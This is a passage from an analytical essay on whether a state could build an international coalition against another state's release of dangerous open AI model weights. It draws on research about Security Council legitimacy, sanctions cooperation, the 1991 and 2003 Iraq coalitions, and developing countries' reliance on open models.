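The two lines of research are hard to reconcile fully, because Chapman and Reiter found an effect only for the Council. But their data cover all kinds of disputes over half a century, while Chu deals with humanitarian interventions by democracies. On either account, a statement by A's usual allies would do little to persuade people in Cairo or Jakarta. Support from a regional organisation, or a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI, might help A more there.

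### Why approval persuades

*The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (Voeten 2005) argues that governments and citizens generally look to the Council for political reassurance about an intervention's consequences, not for a judgment of whether it is right. If the major powers have agreed to an operation, it is less likely to start a wider war or to let one state dominate the others.

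Alexander Thompson's *Coercion through IOs* (2006) uses the 1990–91 Kuwait crisis to argue that seeking Security Council approval can win support because of the information it gives foreign leaders and voters. A powerful state that goes to the Council accepts delay and limits on its actions. Other leaders can infer that its aims are limited, since a state planning to conquer a region would not want those restrictions. Their voters, who know less about the dispute, can take the Council's approval as a sign that the policy serves more than one country's interests.

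In R's case, other governments will suspect A of protecting its own AI companies from a free competitor. A could make that suspicion less plausible by applying to the Council, offering to let neutral experts test the model, and promising to lift every measure when the tests are finished. The risk for A is that the tests might show that the model is safe enough to publish.

### From wars to sanctions

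Most of this evidence concerns military action. Countries that impose sanctions do not usually lose soldiers, so voters follow sanctions less closely than military action, although exporters and companies that use R's products watch them closely. Nearly all the experiments also measure public opinion rather than whether governments joined a coalition, so they are weak evidence about governments that care more about a trade partner than about polls.

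Some evidence suggests that international institutions help states cooperate on sanctions. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) analysed 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and found that states cooperated more when an international institution had called for sanctions, and when the leading state had accepted substantial costs itself. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, Britain persuaded the European Community to ban Argentine imports. Italy and Ireland dropped out in May, but the others continued. Martin attributes much of Britain's success to the Community, where governments could link the sanctions to bargaining over budgets and other matters.

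The institution in that example served as a place to make deals, and its legal authority over Argentina was irrelevant. The correlation may also exaggerate the effect, because institutions tend to call for sanctions that their members already want. But a later study, Daniel Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), supports Martin on one point. It found that informal coalitions often fail because members resume trading with the target, and that the support of an international organisation makes this less likely.

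There is less evidence on how voters react when their own government's sanctions break the law. Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014), an experiment on American attitudes to import restrictions, found that learning a restriction would violate a trade agreement mainly affected people without strong views on trade. If the same is true of AI, a WTO complaint by R would have little effect on voters who already fear or use the model, but it might sway the large group that has never thought about open weights.

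No study has tested support for sanctions over a weight release. The opinion research probably applies best to democracies allied with A, where a public hearing in the Council would reassure undecided voters. We can infer much less from it about countries that hope to build industries on free models.

### The coalitions of 1991 and 2003

The two wars against Iraq are the usual evidence that legal authority attracts partners. In 1991 the Security Council had clearly authorised force, but in 2003 the United States and Britain relied on the disputed argument that this authorisation had revived.

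| | 1991 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 35 states contributed forces or other personnel | The White House listed 49 supporters; four supplied nearly all the ground troops for the invasion |
| American troops in the region | About 540,000 at the peak | Very roughly 250,000 |
| Other troops | More than 200,000, including large Saudi, British, Egyptian, French and Syrian contingents | About 46,000 British, 2,000 Australian and 200 Polish |
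| Cost-sharing | Other states pledged about $54 billion towards American costs of about $61 billion | The United States paid nearly all its own costs and subsidised several partners |

The 2003 coalition had more members than the 1991 coalition but was much weaker. Several members had no army, and some gave only political support. The US Government Accountability Office later found that the United States had spent about $1.5 billion on transport, supplies and other help for partners' troops in Iraq. In 1991, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had paid about two-thirds of the allied contributions, and Japan and Germany had paid most of the rest.

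Some governments said they stayed out because there was no new Council resolution. Canada had fought in 1991, but Prime Minister Jean Chrétien told parliament on 17 March 2003 that it would not take part without new Council approval. France and Germany opposed the invasion, though Germany let the United States use bases on its territory.

The wars differed in much more than their legal basis. In 1990 Iraq had annexed a neighbour, Saudi Arabia feared it would be next, and the aim was limited to freeing Kuwait. Those facts helped produce both the Council's vote and the coalition. Even without a vote, the coalition could have relied on Kuwait's right of self-defence. In 2003 Iraq had not recently attacked anyone, the evidence about its weapons was disputed, and the aim was to remove its government. The countries that had paid most in 1991 were also less afraid of Iraq by then.

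R's case resembles the 2003 Iraq war more than the 1991 Gulf War because A also relies on a technical assessment of a future danger. Governments remember that American and British claims about Iraqi weapons were wrong. Legal authority would help A partly because other governments would have to examine the evidence before granting it.

### The case that interest and power decide

Sceptics think that states join coalitions because of alliances, threats and payments, and use the law to explain choices they have already made. Andrew Bennett, Joseph Lepgold and Danny Unger's *Burden-Sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (1994) found that dependence on the United States for security explained much of what Germany, Japan and others contributed. The United States forgave about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt, and cut most of its aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against the resolution authorising force.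 Randall Newnham's *Coalition of the Bribed and Bullied?* (2008) describes similar economic incentives and threats before the 2003 Iraq war.

Powerful states can even influence those who give the approval. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) found that a country's American aid rises by 59% while it holds one of the Council's elected seats, and by more in years when the Council has important issues before it.

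The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine is stronger evidence for the sceptics. The invasion was one of the clearest breaches of international law, and 141 states voted to condemn it in March 2022, but only about 45 imposed sanctions. Nearly all of those were in Europe or allied with the United States. India and Brazil, among others, kept buying Russian fuel or fertiliser. The legal case against R is far weaker than that against Russia, so A should not expect a good legal argument to persuade states that would lose from sanctions.

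But interest does not explain everything. Britain depends heavily on American intelligence and military help, yet it refused to let the United States use its bases at the start of the Iran war and accepted a public quarrel with Washington. Turkey's parliament refused to admit American troops, which meant giving up billions of dollars in American aid. Nolte and Aust, two German international lawyers, describe the dilemma of European states and Canada, which are close American allies but wary of complicity in American operations.

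A government's interests probably determine whether it wants to help, while the law affects how much it can do and for how long. The law's influence is greatest in democracies with independent legal advisers, and when the request involves force. It is weakest in states that would not help A anyway, or when A asks for something that needs no legal excuse.

### Who depends on open models

R's release would benefit many of the states whose support A needs. A country without its own AI laboratory can download an open model, run it on local machines and adapt it to local languages. It doesn't have to send its hospitals' records to a foreign company, and no foreign government can cut off its access. A university in Dakar may gain far more from an open model than one in California, where researchers can choose among the best closed models.

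Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this case to the Security Council in December 2024. He said many governments would find it unacceptable for a handful of companies to control the information their citizens see. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024) records his claims that people had downloaded Meta's open Llama models 650 million times since mid-2023 and published 85,000 models derived from them. Meta was promoting Llama, so LeCun had an obvious interest, but the numbers do suggest how widely people build on open weights. He also said there was no evidence that the models of that time increased danger much more than search engines and textbooks. R's evaluators have reached the opposite conclusion about a much more capable model.

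Developing countries at the UN have mostly asked for access to AI and a share in making the rules. At one meeting, Algeria, Sierra Leone and Guyana stressed the digital divide and wanted help building their own capacity. They also called for developing countries to have an equal part in designing AI security arrangements. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, and that equitable access was a prominent theme.

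The speakers did not demand the unrestricted release of every model. A government can want free tools for its schools and still fear an epidemic, especially if its health system is weak. But A's request would come at a bad time, because China, according to The News International, has told the same governments that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity". If A offers only a ban, it will seem to confirm the complaint that rich countries want to keep the technology for themselves.

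A's own companies may depend on R's models too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, good and easy to customise. The chairs called this use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They proposed keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

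The chairs' report could help either side. It gives A a reason to act early, before more businesses depend on R's laboratory. But businesses that already depend on it will lobby against a broad ban, and R can ask why a model that American companies use every day is too dangerous for anyone else. A could answer that R's new model is far more capable than the ones those companies use, if that is true.

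### Enforcement against some publishers and not others

The charge of hypocrisy would be hard to avoid if companies in A, B or C publish weights themselves. Among American companies, OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Google, Nvidia and Meta have published others. The House chairs recommended building up American open models as an alternative to Chinese ones. A government can consistently support the release of ordinary models and oppose the release of a very dangerous one, but this position will convince others only if it judges the danger of domestic and foreign models by the same standard.

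Unequal enforcement does not make retorsion unlawful, but it weakens A's due diligence claim and makes it harder for A to persuade governments that have seen similar inequality elsewhere. Many of them resent a nuclear order that recognises five states as lawful possessors of nuclear weapons and punishes some others for seeking them. They would resist a similar arrangement for AI, particularly one without a treaty.

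A could answer part of the objection by accepting the same rule for itself. It would publish the level of biological or cyber capability at which it objects to a release, let the same foreign experts test its own companies' models, and stop any of those companies from crossing the threshold. This could be costly, because releasing open models is one way for American companies to compete with Chinese ones abroad, and a delay that applied only to the coalition's companies would leave the market to companies outside it.

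A could also offer a substitute. It might give universities and hospitals in poorer countries cheap access to a comparable model through an API, or help R's laboratory publish a version without the dangerous abilities. Neither would be as good as R's full weights for a government that fears losing access in a future dispute. A long-term contract that A could not cancel for political reasons would reduce that fear, but probably not remove it.

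### What a coalition against State R could sustain

A coalition could most easily agree on a joint request for a 90-day delay and independent tests. The request breaches no legal duty and requires little of the partners, and even governments that like open models could support it. If R refused, the same states could keep the model out of government systems, deny visas to the laboratory's directors and share warnings about misuse.

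Restrictions on chips would also be fairly durable if the main suppliers took part. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting exports of chip-making equipment. Both countries used their own national security laws, and their rules did not name China. Three governments were enough to make the restrictions effective because their companies dominated the market. A could organise a similar group against R's laboratory without persuading a hundred states or arguing about collective countermeasures.

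The weakness of this approach is that suppliers outside the group gain customers. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Alibaba and a platform using Huawei's processors had already adapted their systems to run it (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). If R can train its next model on chips from outside the group, companies in A, B and C will soon complain that they are losing sales for nothing.

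A ban on hosting R's weights would be harder to maintain. Even a ban that covered only this model and survived in court would lose support if the model proved useful, no attack followed and people could still download it from a neighbouring country.

A general trade embargo or a freeze of R's reserves would probably not attract a wide coalition before someone used the model in an attack. The European Union needs the agreement of all 27 members for new sanctions, so a single government could block them if its country traded heavily with R or had a company that publishes weights. If criminals used the model to kill many people, governments would quickly become more willing to accept heavy costs.

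A military coalition is the least likely kind. When an ally's legal case is doubtful, partners that want to help often look for a narrower role they can defend. Britain, for example, limited the use of its bases to strikes on missiles that Iran was firing at its neighbours. A could not offer its partners such a role before R's model had been used in an attack. They might give vaccines to A's hospitals and security updates to its companies, but most would refuse to refuel A's bombers.
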